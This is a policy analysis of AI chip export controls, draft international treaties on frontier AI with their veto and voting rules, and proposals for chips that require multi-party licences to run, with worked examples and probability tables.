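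The conditions serve both security and industrial policy. An American laboratory must test samples from every shipment to confirm that the chips perform no better than the application claims, a check that would have caught a deception like Toshiba Machine's. The Chinese buyer must screen remote users. The exporter must show that the sale will not delay any American customer's order, and its total shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped to users in the United States. By late 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under these licences.

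Many members of Congress thought the president should not decide on chip licences alone. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for the AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress block a licence by joint resolution (Roll Call, *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, 2026). The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, compared this power to Congress's role in arms sales. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, opposed the bill and endorsed a complaint that it would handicap Trump's strategy towards China. Under the bill as introduced, the Commerce Department would have to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain licences (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, 2026).

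The president could veto the resolution, as he can veto one blocking a nuclear agreement, so Congress would usually need a two-thirds vote in both houses to stop a sale he wanted.

A flat ban would matter more. At the start of December 2026 congressional leaders agreed to put the AI Overwatch Act and two related bills into the annual defence bill, according to people who spoke to Eastland, in *US Congress Moves Closer to Tougher Curbs on Nvidia, Chip Sales*. The act would forbid sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Eastland's sources said that the bills had changed little, which suggests that the vote on licences survived too. Congress had yet to pass the package. (One of the other bills, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to track the location of exported chips.)

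### Dutch machines and Chinese minerals

The Netherlands has more leverage than most countries because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has never licensed the sale of these machines to China. In 2023 it also began requiring licences for the better machines of the previous generation.

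In October 2023 the United States used its own law to claim control over two ASML models bound for advanced Chinese factories, both slightly older than the models the Netherlands already controlled. In September 2024 the Netherlands brought both under Dutch licensing, so ASML now applied to the Dutch government instead of the US government. The Netherlands regained this authority largely by making the decisions the United States would have made. When the United States extended its authority over foreign-made chipmaking tools that December, it exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had similar controls of their own.

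The Match Act, the third bill headed for the defence package, would require American officials to negotiate with allies for a period and then impose controls on the allies' companies even if the allies have not agreed. An earlier draft would have banned ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China. The current draft would require it to get American permission, which Eastland notes is a small win for the toolmakers. ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its revenue this year.

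China copied the American method on 9 October 2025, when it announced that foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export many products if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1 per cent or more of their value. Rare earths are metals used in magnets, motors and chipmaking equipment, and China refines most of the world's supply. The rules also covered some foreign goods made with Chinese rare-earth technology, much as American rules cover foreign chips made with American tools.

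China's newer mineral controls never took full effect. Trump and Xi Jinping met at the end of October, and in November China suspended the controls for a year, though it kept an earlier set of rare-earth licences. The United States also suspended a rule from September 2025, which had extended trade restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. That suspension lasts until 9 November 2026 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). The Greek news site Liberal reported that Trump postponed the rule as part of the talks on delaying China's mineral controls.

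China won a concession within weeks because it was willing to do serious damage to American industry. The Netherlands, a close ally, was not willing to do so and gained only the right to administer the American policy itself. Most chip importers could not do such damage even if they wanted to. The concession to China also weakens the claim that American controls rest on security alone, since the United States was willing to trade one away.

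### Smuggling and substitutes

The American case for the licences is that advanced chips help China's armed forces and AI companies, and that the United States should keep its lead while it has one. Alvarez & Marsal call the controls a "retardant" because they impose costs and delays even when some chips get through. There is also a commercial argument for the Gulf deals, that China will find it harder to win the market if the region builds on American technology.

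The research group Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into mainland China by the end of 2025, according to Alvarez & Marsal. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. In 2024, journalists found eight smuggling networks that had each handled a deal worth more than $100 million.

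The controls have probably slowed China down, though the range of Epoch's estimate is too wide to be confident about how much. Alvarez & Marsal argue that nobody would spend so much on evading controls that did not work. That spending shows that Chinese companies badly want the chips and pay extra for them, but not that the delay is long enough to matter. A better argument is that China would surely have bought far more chips if it could have ordered them openly.

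The bigger long-term problem may be that countries switch to Chinese suppliers. Huawei spent $27.5 billion on research and development in 2025. In April 2026 its cloud business began offering AI models in nine more countries, including Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Singapore and Brazil. A country that can rent a good enough system from Huawei has less reason to accept American inspectors. Chinese suppliers would have expanded even without the controls, so it is hard to say how much of their growth the controls caused.

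### The importers' fear of being cut off

Governments that buy American chips worry most about what happens once their hospitals, banks and ministries depend on them. European officials talk about an American "kill switch". In *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft*, Chavez (2026) counted nearly 130 government-backed "sovereign AI" projects in more than 50 countries by January 2026, up from about 40 in some 30 countries in 2024. These projects aim to put AI models, data or computing under national control.

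The Trump administration also uses the phrase "sovereign AI", but more narrowly, to describe the control it offers partners over how they configure and use American systems. It has not promised them uninterrupted access to the best chips or a right to keep operating if American policy changes. American law can also compel American cloud providers to hand over data they hold abroad.

If the United States refuses a licence for new chips, the chips a country already owns keep running, so "kill switch" is an exaggeration for them. The country falls behind gradually as it misses newer chips. An American cloud operator, however, could cut off its service overnight. Chips that need regular outside approval to run would create the same risk for hardware that a country owns.

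The fear of sudden rule changes is well founded. In January 2025 Malaysia learned that it would face a national cap. The United States dropped the cap in May, but 18 months later Malaysia needed licences. Data centres take years to build and pay off, so they are hard to plan under rules that change this often. Israel, a close American partner, had a similar surprise in November 2026, when its chip designers could not qualify for a status that let foreign factories ship their chips without a licence.

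Sovereign AI projects do not yet give most countries an alternative to American chips. India has one of the most ambitious programmes, with public data, subsidised computing and models in Indian languages, but American chips remain central to it. Chavez warns that some sovereignty rules are disguised trade barriers.

He suggests that the United States could offer clearer terms on when it may suspend access, and practical rights for partners to move their systems elsewhere. Japan's nuclear agreement, which gave it 30 years of advance consent, shows that Washington can make such promises when it wants a partner enough. A chip importer should ask for something similar before it builds, because it will have much less bargaining power once the data centre is finished.

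## Draft AI agreements and the vetoes they contain

American chip licences give one government a veto over many others. Researchers have also drafted agreements that would share a veto over AI among several governments or give it to an international body. No government has adopted any of these drafts, but some are detailed enough to show who could stop whom.

Two of the drafts would prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The more recent is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to halt the race to build such systems. The other, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone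 Builds It, Everyone Dies* and states that its writers are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law.

The other two proposals would let frontier AI continue under supervision. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would supply advanced chips only to countries with adequate safeguards. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, describes a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. Forethought presents the proposal as work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong.

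| Draft | Who can block a training run | Threshold | If the holder stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | The United States or China, each alone | Approval above 10^22 FLOP, ban above 10^24 | The run cannot start |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | An international agency | Approval above 10^22 FLOP, ban above 10^24 | The run may start after 30 days, unless the agency asks for more time |
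| Belfield | Domestic regulators, with chip suppliers as a backstop | Closer scrutiny above 10^26 FLOP, rising over time | A country without a finding of compliance gets no advanced chips |
| Forethought | The project's members, by weighted vote | Approval above 10^27 FLOP | The run cannot start |

The ban in the first two drafts starts at 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of the level at which Forethought's project would require approval. It would cover models that already exist. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

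### Two vetoes or a majority vote

In the November 2025 draft, the United States and China are the first members of an Executive Council that acts by consensus, so either can block any of its decisions. Each can also veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, whose staff would set technical limits and coordinate inspections.

Every other country that joins takes on the same duties but gets no vote. It can suggest amendments, but the council does not have to adopt them. Amendments take effect as soon as the council agrees, so a country could be bound by a rule it never accepted. It could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment.

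The book's draft has a 15-member council, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten others elected for two years. Each member has one vote, and most decisions need a majority, so no country can veto them. Amendments need the acceptance of every party. If the council recommends an amendment, a party that doesn't respond within 90 days is counted as accepting it, but a single rejection still blocks it. A small country would have little say over daily decisions but could veto changes to the treaty.

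The two drafts share much of their wording, so the change in voting rules looks deliberate. Scher and colleagues argue that any agreement needs American and Chinese participation, and that a council with few members can change the rules more quickly. They are probably right that neither country would sign a treaty under which eight other states could outvote it, but a council of two rivals can change the rules quickly only when both agree.

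### A training run in Chile

Suppose Chile has joined the book's treaty but has no seat on the council, and a Chilean company plans a training run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP. The treaty leaves runs below 10^22 alone and bans those above 10^24, so this one needs approval from the new International Superintelligence Agency:

1. Chile reports the run before it starts, with all the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP. It also has to give the agency's staff supervised access to the data. If the access is inadequate, the agency can refuse the run.
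2. If the agency does not respond within 30 days, Chile has tacit approval. But the agency can extend the period by giving notice that it needs more time, and there is no limit on extensions. Chile can appeal against excessive delay to the agency's director-general or the council.
3. During the run, the agency can monitor progress and ask for saved copies of the model. If it finds worrying capabilities or behaviour, it can order a pause until it considers the run safe. It can also pause a whole class of runs.

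This run would take about six days on 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips, assuming they work at half their peak speed in a common low-precision format. The company would therefore wait five times as long for an answer as it would take to train the model, even without an extension.

The unlimited extensions bring this rule close to prior consent. However, the agency must act to keep the deadline from passing, whereas American officials can block the reprocessing of nuclear fuel by doing nothing. A pause is harder for Chile to challenge because the draft sets no time limit for one and provides no special appeal. Chile would have to use the general dispute procedure, which leads back to the council.

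The company then plans a second run, of 2 × 10^24 FLOP. This is above the ban's threshold, so silence is no longer enough to allow it, and Chile needs an exception. Exceptions are meant for activities such as safety tests, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. The director-general must consider the activity safe, and two-thirds of the council must vote for the exception.

If the required two-thirds is of all 15 members, Chile needs ten votes and any six members can block it. The five permanent members of the Security Council would need one more vote to block it. Chile's company could not avoid the vote by continuing to train its first model, because the treaty also bans further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP.

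The November 2025 draft would be much stricter with the first run. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve it in writing, and they would have no deadline for doing so. The company could use only training methods on an approved list. The technical body would pass its information about the run to the American and Chinese governments, whereas the book's agency would keep such information confidential unless it found a violation. For the second run, the technical body could grant an exception, but either government could veto it.

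(The commentary in Scher and colleagues describes runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP as needing "reporting but not approval", which contradicts their own treaty text. Negotiators would need to fix this, since it decides whether there is a veto at all.)

### A veto over tighter limits

A veto over the technical body also lets the United States or China keep the rules loose. Suppose the technical body finds that new methods have made runs of 5 × 10^23 FLOP dangerous, and wants to lower the ban's threshold to 10^23. China might suspect the change was aimed at its more efficient companies, or the United States might not want to stop a project already under way. Either could veto the change, and the old threshold would remain.

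In an emergency, the limit can change immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Either of the two governments could therefore bring back the old limit by withholding its approval, even if the danger had not changed. The book's draft also has a 30-day rule, but it lets a majority of the members voting keep the new limit.

Fixed compute limits get weaker over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take only 10^22 in a little over four years, and nobody would have to report it.

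Both drafts therefore restrict research that makes training more efficient, including publishing, teaching and funding it. This would give an outside body a veto over what a country's scientists may study. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but see no other way to keep the limits meaningful. They expect some progress to continue even with a research ban, so the council would have to lower the limits from time to time.

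Scher and colleagues count the consensus rule as a strength because it helps the agreement resist pressure to relax its limits, but the rule also makes the limits hard to tighten. An AI treaty could instead reverse the default, as the Iran deal did for sanctions, and keep an emergency limit in place until the council voted to remove it. This would give the director-general a lot of power, and Scher and colleagues worry about overzealous officials imposing misguided restrictions. However, if their estimate of the danger is right, letting a limit lapse would be a worse mistake than keeping one a few months too long.

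### Chips in return for safeguards

Belfield's agreement would use limits on chip exports to enforce common AI safeguards. Each country would regulate its own AI companies, and an International AI Agency would set the safeguards and check whether countries followed them. Members would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to a country that the agency had not found compliant. If that country later met the standards, members could reconsider.

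The domestic regulator, rather than a foreign official, would approve each training run. The outside veto would apply to the country's ability to accumulate enough chips for the largest runs, and it would take effect gradually as the country's existing chips went out of date. Under the nuclear agreements, by contrast, a country could keep using its old reactors and stored plutonium for decades.

Belfield expects countries to cooperate, partly to prevent unsafe AI from being developed elsewhere and partly to keep their companies from losing business to a "compute haven" with weaker rules. The agreement would need only a few active members, since the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the crucial steps in making the chips.

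This plan could encourage smuggling. Belfield replied in 2024 that the existing export controls already had this problem, and that most assessments found little smuggling. Later estimates of smuggling into China weaken that reply. The incentive to smuggle would be weaker if a country could get the chips legally by improving its safeguards, but that would not help with a government that wanted to avoid inspection.

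### What 48 per cent of the votes can block

Forethought takes its voting system from Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global network of communications satellites. Its "Intelsat for AGI" would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares and the other founders 15 per cent between them. A further 10 per cent would go to countries in good standing, and later members and investors could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Shareholders would have votes in proportion to their shares, except for companies, which would have no votes.

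The proposal's main text requires major decisions to have two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, but the draft treaty in its appendix requires only two-thirds of the votes.

| Rule | What the United States needs | Who else can block |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority (most decisions) | Only its own votes | Nobody |
| Two-thirds of votes | Another 14⅔ percentage points | Any group with more than 33⅓ of the other 48 points |
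| Two-thirds of votes and of founders | Another 14⅔ points and five other founders | The same group, or any four founders |

The United States can block any decision, because the other 48 per cent of the vote is not a majority. The founders' rule would let any four of the eight other founders stop a major decision. Without it, all eight together could not stop one with their 15 per cent, or even with the 25 per cent they would have if all the countries in good standing joined them.

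These figures assume that every share carries a vote. If 22 or more of the 100 percentage points carried no vote, and the project counted only the remaining votes, the United States alone would have two-thirds. This could easily happen if companies bought most of the shares on offer, and it could even be true on the first day, before anyone had bought them. A final treaty would have to prevent this, or the United States' allies could lose their veto without any amendment to the treaty.

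Most of these votes would concern the project's own business. But members would also promise not to train models above 10^27 FLOP at home without the project's approval, which gives the project a veto over training outside it. The draft treaty does not list such approvals as major decisions, so they would presumably need only a simple majority. The United States could then approve its own large training runs, but Japan would need American consent.

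The real Intelsat protected the allies somewhat better. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) reports that the United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes and could never fall below 50.5 per cent. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed 12.5 percentage points more than the US share, which required some European support. After 60 days without agreement, the requirement fell to 8.5 points for some of these decisions, including budgets and launches. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 points between them, so Europe could only delay those decisions.

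In practice, Intelsat's members made most decisions unanimously. The United States had also promised to renegotiate, and from 1973 a new agreement capped its share at 40 per cent. Forethought's draft contains a similar promise to replace the first arrangement within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. But Intelsat always needed other countries' ground stations and telephone traffic. After AGI, the United States might need its allies much less, so they would be wise to settle the permanent voting rules beforehand.

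### Which drafts cover deployment

Forethought gives allies the clearest say over deployment, because deploying a model is a major decision. Releasing its weights and limiting the goals and values that developers may train into it are also major decisions.

Belfield would regulate deployment through domestic law. Independent experts would test a new model, and a national regulator could require more tests or protections before letting the company release it. The outside veto would apply only if the agency made such release rules part of its safeguards. A country that allowed the release of dangerous models could then lose its supply of chips.

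The other two drafts focus on training. They ban deploying superintelligence and would let inspectors limit how chips operate, but companies could keep offering existing AI services. Scher and colleagues prefer to stop dangerous systems before anyone trains them, because it is much harder to check what a trained model is doing. They warn that if an existing model could cause catastrophic harm or substantially automate AI development, a treaty would need to control its use too. In August 2025 they did not think models had clearly reached that point. Since a treaty might take years to negotiate, its drafters should probably not rely on that judgement.

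### The dispute over nuclear analogies

Belfield compares AI chips to enriched uranium because both are hard to make and require large, visible facilities to use. The chip supply chain is also more concentrated. Each of the nuclear-related goods that supplier countries control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. The plan follows the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts nuclear exports to countries that do not accept the IAEA's safeguards.

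The nuclear analogy is good for chips but much weaker for training limits, because the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls by two-thirds every year and the uranium needed for a bomb does not. Scher and colleagues cite a 1974 treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons as a precedent for numerical limits, but kilotons measure the explosion itself, while FLOP measures only the computation used to train a model. They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. Belfield accepts that the case for his institutions would be much weaker if algorithms improved a lot or companies learned to spread training across many small sites.

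The nuclear system also took a long time to build. The IAEA was founded in 1957, but countries did not agree on its model inspection rules until the early 1970s. If the computation needed for a given AI capability kept falling by a factor of three each year, it would fall by a factor of about 1.6 million in 13 years, which is about as long as those rules took.

Scher and colleagues model much of their dispute procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention gives an accused country ten days to explain itself, and their draft shortens this to five because AI moves faster. The draft also borrows the convention's challenge inspections, but both council members would have to approve each one, so either could block an inspection of its own sites.

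They use these precedents to show that governments can agree to such measures, and do not claim that the measures worked. They note that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They think even one such failure with superintelligence would be a catastrophe, so their draft goes further than the treaties it copies and includes an explicit right to attack a violator's data centres as a last resort. But the precedents offer little reassurance that a treaty can avoid even one failure.

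Forethought thinks AGI should be compared to satellites, not weapons, because people will probably use it mainly for commercial purposes. Satellites were both commercially valuable and strategically important. Forethought acknowledges that AGI has higher stakes and more important military uses than satellites did. But the United States depends more on its allies for AI than it did for satellites, which gives those allies more bargaining power.

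A country's choice of analogy affects the veto it should want. Letting one cautious government stop a project makes sense if AI is mainly dangerous, while shares and weighted votes are more useful if AI is mainly a profitable technology that some countries fear missing out on. AI seems to be both, so the Intelsat model probably addresses allies' fears of exclusion better than the danger of an accident.

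### Duopoly, authoritarian misuse and breakout

Many governments would object to an agreement that let the United States and China decide what everyone else could build. Scher and colleagues reply that the voting rules reflect who has the power to develop advanced AI, and that the council could add other important states later. They expect most countries to join for security and access to AI infrastructure, and some that refuse to face sanctions. These incentives may explain why countries would sign, but they do not make the arrangement fair. A country that accepts strict limits on its own AI could at least ask for a vote on amendments.

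Forethought concedes a similar problem, calling its choice of founders unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population. It considered a project led by the United Nations, which would be more legitimate, but thought it less feasible and more likely to get stuck in the Security Council. It also prefers a coalition to an American project because the other members could help prevent an AI-enabled dictatorship. That argument depends heavily on those members having a real veto, which is another reason to keep the founders' rule.

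The drafts could also help governments abuse their power. A state would know where every large group of chips is, monitor what the chips do and keep track of AI researchers, and it could use the same system against its critics. Scher and colleagues accept this risk but think the alternative is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. They suggest narrow powers, transparency and international oversight to limit abuse.

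This reply is persuasive only if superintelligence is likely to arrive fairly soon. Someone who thinks it is decades away would be accepting a new surveillance system now to prevent a distant danger. The American and Chinese governments would also oversee each other, and neither has an obvious reason to object when the other watches its own citizens.

Another worry is breakout, in which a country leaves the agreement and races to build superintelligence before others can stop it. Scher and colleagues would let countries keep their chips to preserve the benefits of existing AI, so a breakout could be quick. If countries destroyed their chips and factories instead, rebuilding them might take a decade or more. To guard against breakout, Scher and colleagues rely on monitoring, limits on chip production and the threat of force. They also mention hardware that could shut down a departing country's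 chips.

The threat of force might deter a small country, but it is much less credible against the United States or China, which both have nuclear weapons. A breakout by either would probably end the agreement, as North Korea's departure ended the attempt to inspect its nuclear sites. The draft therefore depends on both governments continuing to believe that superintelligence would be as dangerous for the winner as for the loser.

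### How far governments are from an agreement

Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not exist, and they sketched a gradual path to it. In the first stage, the American and Chinese leaders would make a joint declaration on responsible AI and promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other vital systems. In the second, the two governments would open secure lines of communication, exchange confidential reports on their most important AI systems and notify each other of major training runs. Negotiations on a training ban would come only in the third stage.

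By late 2026 governments had barely begun to work toward international agreements on AI compute and deployment. In September the United States announced a dialogue with China on advanced AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents. Some leaders called at the United Nations for control of frontier models, but the United States opposed global regulation.

A channel for incidents could reduce the risk that one government mistakes an accident for an attack, but it gives neither government a veto. The notices of training runs in the second stage would still leave each country free to go ahead over the other's objections, as France could at Lake Lanoux. The United States would have to change its position a great deal before it let China, or even its closest allies, forbid an American company to train a model.

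## Chips that need several parties' approval to run

Under the draft treaties, a government that lost a vote over a training run would still have working chips and could start the run anyway. Some researchers want to prevent this by building the veto into the hardware. A chip, or the sealed case around it, would block large workloads unless it held a valid licence signed by enough keyholders. The Thor missiles used a similar system, with one physical key for each government.

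### How a licence runs out

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes putting thousands of small "security blocks" in each AI chip. Each block would control a simple operation that the chip cannot do without, such as routing data. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5 per cent of an Nvidia H100. Each block keeps a usage allowance:

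1. The allowance is zero when the chip switches on. The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to whoever issues licences.
2. If the issuer approves, it uses a secret key to sign a licence for that number. The block checks the signature and adds a set amount to its allowance.
3. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. To keep going, the owner has to get another licence, with a new random number, before the allowance runs out.
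4. At zero, the block stops doing its job and the chip becomes useless.

The issuer can therefore refuse by doing nothing. Petrie chose this "deadman's switch" because nobody can reliably send an off signal to a chip that is offline in an unknown location. This is a stricter form of prior consent than the American veto over reprocessing, because a data centre that is already running would stop if the keyholders did nothing.

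A refusal takes effect only when the current licence expires, so it matters what the licence measures. Petrie's allowance is a number of operations, which would fit a treaty limit in FLOP quite well. Other designs use time, which is why *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists a reliable clock among the requirements. If 10,000 H100s have a 90-day licence with no other limit and the keyholders decide on the first day to refuse renewal, the chips can still perform almost 8 × 10^25 FLOP before they stop.

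*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that would shut down or run at reduced capacity once their licence expired, until the operator obtained a new one.

### Five keyholders

If k of n keyholders must sign a request, any n−k+1 of them can block it by refusing, because fewer than k are left to sign. With five keyholders and four required signatures, it takes two refusals to block a request.

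If each of the five keyholders independently refuses 5 per cent of legitimate requests, the chance that all five sign is 0.95^5, or about 77 per cent. If four signatures are enough, we add the chance that exactly one keyholder refuses, 5 × 0.95^4 × 0.05, and the total rises to 97.7 per cent. The last column of the table shows the chance that four quarterly renewals in a row succeed.

| Signatures required | Refusals that block | One request succeeds | Four in a row succeed |
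|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 77.4% | 36% |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 97.7% | 91% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 99.9% | 99.5% |

A unanimity rule would therefore be very impractical if licences expired often, even if every keyholder usually cooperated. But requiring fewer signatures lets a smaller group of keyholders approve a run that they should have stopped.

The independence assumption makes the lower two rows look much safer than they are. Governments refuse together because they are allies or have the same quarrel with the country that is asking. If three of the five always act as a bloc, and refuse 5 per cent of the time, the failure rate of the three-signature rule rises from about one in 860 to one in 20.

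An average refusal rate also doesn't show who gets refused. A rate of 5 per cent could mean occasional mistakes spread over everyone, or that one country in 20 never gets a licence. In a political dispute, the chance of refusal could jump to 100 per cent for the country concerned, and setting k below five won't help if enough keyholders are on the other side. The arithmetic is useful for planning around slow offices and honest errors, but it is of little use for predicting what would happen in a trade war.

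### The flexHEG proposal

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose a more general system called flexHEG, which the British research agency ARIA commissioned. An AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the "guarantee processor", which could read the data and instructions going in and out. The processor could prove, for example, that a model took less than a certain number of FLOP to train, without revealing the exact number or the model.

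The processor could also enforce rules, such as blocking any training run above a threshold unless the operator had a current licence, or requiring several states to approve each large run. The power to set these rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to "a quorum of states". If a processor did not install regular updates, perhaps every three months, it would stop the AI chip from working.

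That lets the keyholders veto both changes to the rules and the continued operation of the chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest treating these vetoes differently. In their basic version, all the keyholders, probably major states or blocs, must sign any new rules, but if they cannot agree, a majority can extend the life of the old rules. One state can then block a change but cannot shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign.

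New restrictions would need every approver's agreement, so they would have to wait for the one least worried about the risk, as with the American and Chinese vetoes in the November 2025 draft treaty. Aarne and Petrie consider majority or weighted voting instead, but expect each major state to insist on enough votes to block new rules by itself, since the others could otherwise pass a rule that slowed down its chips. (They put this at n−k votes when a rule needs k of n to pass, but blocking takes n−k+1.) Smaller states might share a key as a group.

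They also describe a "mutual veto", in which each bloc could disable much of the other's AI compute by withholding licences. They do not expect that either bloc would use it often. The veto is meant to give a country that is falling behind some leverage to ask the leader to slow down or share its technology. The leader would need a strong reason to agree to this, such as a real fear of war or of losing control of its own systems.

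### What rivals would need to trust it

A government will not put its data centres under a lock that a rival designed in private. Aarne and Petrie doubt that existing commercial security chips would be good enough, because companies rush them to market and design them for lower stakes. They prefer an open design that every side can examine, or a new one that rivals develop together, justifying each design choice. Rivals may still distrust an open design, since people have long suspected the US National Security Agency of planting subtle weaknesses in two published encryption standards.

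If joint design fails, two blocs could each make a guarantee processor to the same specification, and the device would lock unless the two processors' outputs matched. Each bloc would need to trust only its own processor and the enclosure protecting the comparison. The blocs could also nest one enclosure inside another, so that each would need to trust only its own.

Manufacture needs as much attention as design. Aarne and Petrie suggest that representatives of each major bloc should be present in the factories, and that finished processors should go to randomly chosen testing sites run by someone other than the manufacturer. Inspectors would also thoroughly test about one in 1,000 finished devices. If a batch contained 1,000 compromised devices, they would have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one. Buyers would receive random devices, so nobody could arrange to get a particular batch.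 After the sale, inspectors would still need a register of chips and random visits to check the enclosures.

Before the first chip leaves the factory, the parties also have to agree who controls updates, because the manufacturer would install the public keys used to check the approvers' signatures in each processor during assembly. The parties can admit a new member by amending the treaty, but the chips must also be able to verify that member's signature. Negotiators should decide early how a keyholder can join or leave, and what happens to its key if its government collapses.

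### How close the hardware is

Chips that need several parties' approval to run are not yet for sale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) rates 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The ratings are one author's reading of the published literature, and secret work may be further along.

| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Currently deployable |
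| Embedded off-switches | Requires R&D |
| flexHEG claims about what a chip has done | Requires R&D |
| Licences that the hardware enforces | Requires R&D |
| Remote disablement | Requires R&D; politically speculative |
| Joint cryptographic approval of training runs | Speculative |

Joint approval is the mechanism closest to a shared veto and the least developed. Ansari found no prototype, and nobody had settled how to manage the keys or what to do when a signatory does not respond. As of April 2026, nobody had built Petrie's off-switch or a flexHEG and tested it against physical attack.

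Earlier estimates were more hopeful. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) argued that a change to firmware, the basic software built into a chip, might add licensing to existing chips such as the H100 within a year, though this would leave them open to physical attack. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that one version of flexHEG could probably be designed and tested in under two years, and that owners could then fit it to existing chips. These estimates assumed that somebody would do the work, so the lack of a prototype does not show that they were wrong.

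Ansari uses an estimate that the new chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. A serious effort that began in April 2026 would therefore finish between late 2031 and 2034. That leaves little time to spare, because the power to require such chips depends on a few companies making nearly all of them, and Ansari thinks that this concentration could erode by about 2032, or by 2036 on a more optimistic view.

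*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) is more optimistic about enforcement because it relies less on the chips. It compares eight sets of proposals for AI agreements, of which four include kill switches, four include official approval before training, and three include licensing through firmware. It concludes that if every AI chip were in a monitored building with inspectors present, existing and proposed methods could prevent violations there, because someone could cut the power to the whole site as a last resort.

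Koopmanschap and Barten explicitly assess only technical feasibility, leaving aside sovereignty and legal and commercial obstacles. Leaving out sovereignty matters a lot here because a host government might not let foreign inspectors near the power switch. Ansari considers sovereignty and rates remote disablement as politically speculative because many states would refuse to give others that much leverage.

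### Does a built-in veto make an agreement safer?

The main advantage is that when a party refuses approval, no further enforcement is needed. North Korea could turn inspectors away and keep its nuclear material, but if a country expelled inspectors from a data centre with expiring licences, its chips would soon stop working. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes such licences as part of a global "Compute Pause Button", though it acknowledges that the hardware is not ready.

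Cheating would also be harder, since a government would have to defeat the protection on a large number of chips or make new ones without it. But Aarne and Petrie argue that this can make an agreement less stable. They set the value of keeping the agreement at 1 and compare it with the expected value of breaking it first, W × (1 − p) × q. W is the value of winning an AI race, p is the chance that the race ends in disaster for everyone, and q is the chance that the first to break the agreement wins.

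If W is 1.5 and q is 0.75, breaking the agreement is not worthwhile once p exceeds about 11 per cent. These values are assumed, but the formula shows why q matters. When an agreement relies on monitoring alone, the other side can start racing as soon as it detects a violation. When hardware enforces the rules, the honest side has to free its own chips first, which gives the cheat a longer lead and raises q. The cheat could also refuse to renew the honest side's licences.

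For this reason, Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable, if verification can deal with the risks. That seems right for two well-matched rivals who watch each other closely. The case for a built-in veto is stronger if a violation could do irreversible damage within hours, before anyone could respond. Aarne and Petrie did not find that scenario especially plausible in 2025.

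### Sabotage, coercion and hospitals

Because these chips stop working without a current licence, an attack or a network failure could also stop them. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the signing keys, the chips would be permanently useless. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups of the keys in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring joint signing so that a thief with one party's key could not issue licences. Each licence should last for days so that the chips keep running through a network failure, and the parties should have another way to deliver new licences, such as a satellite link or a hand-carried storage device.

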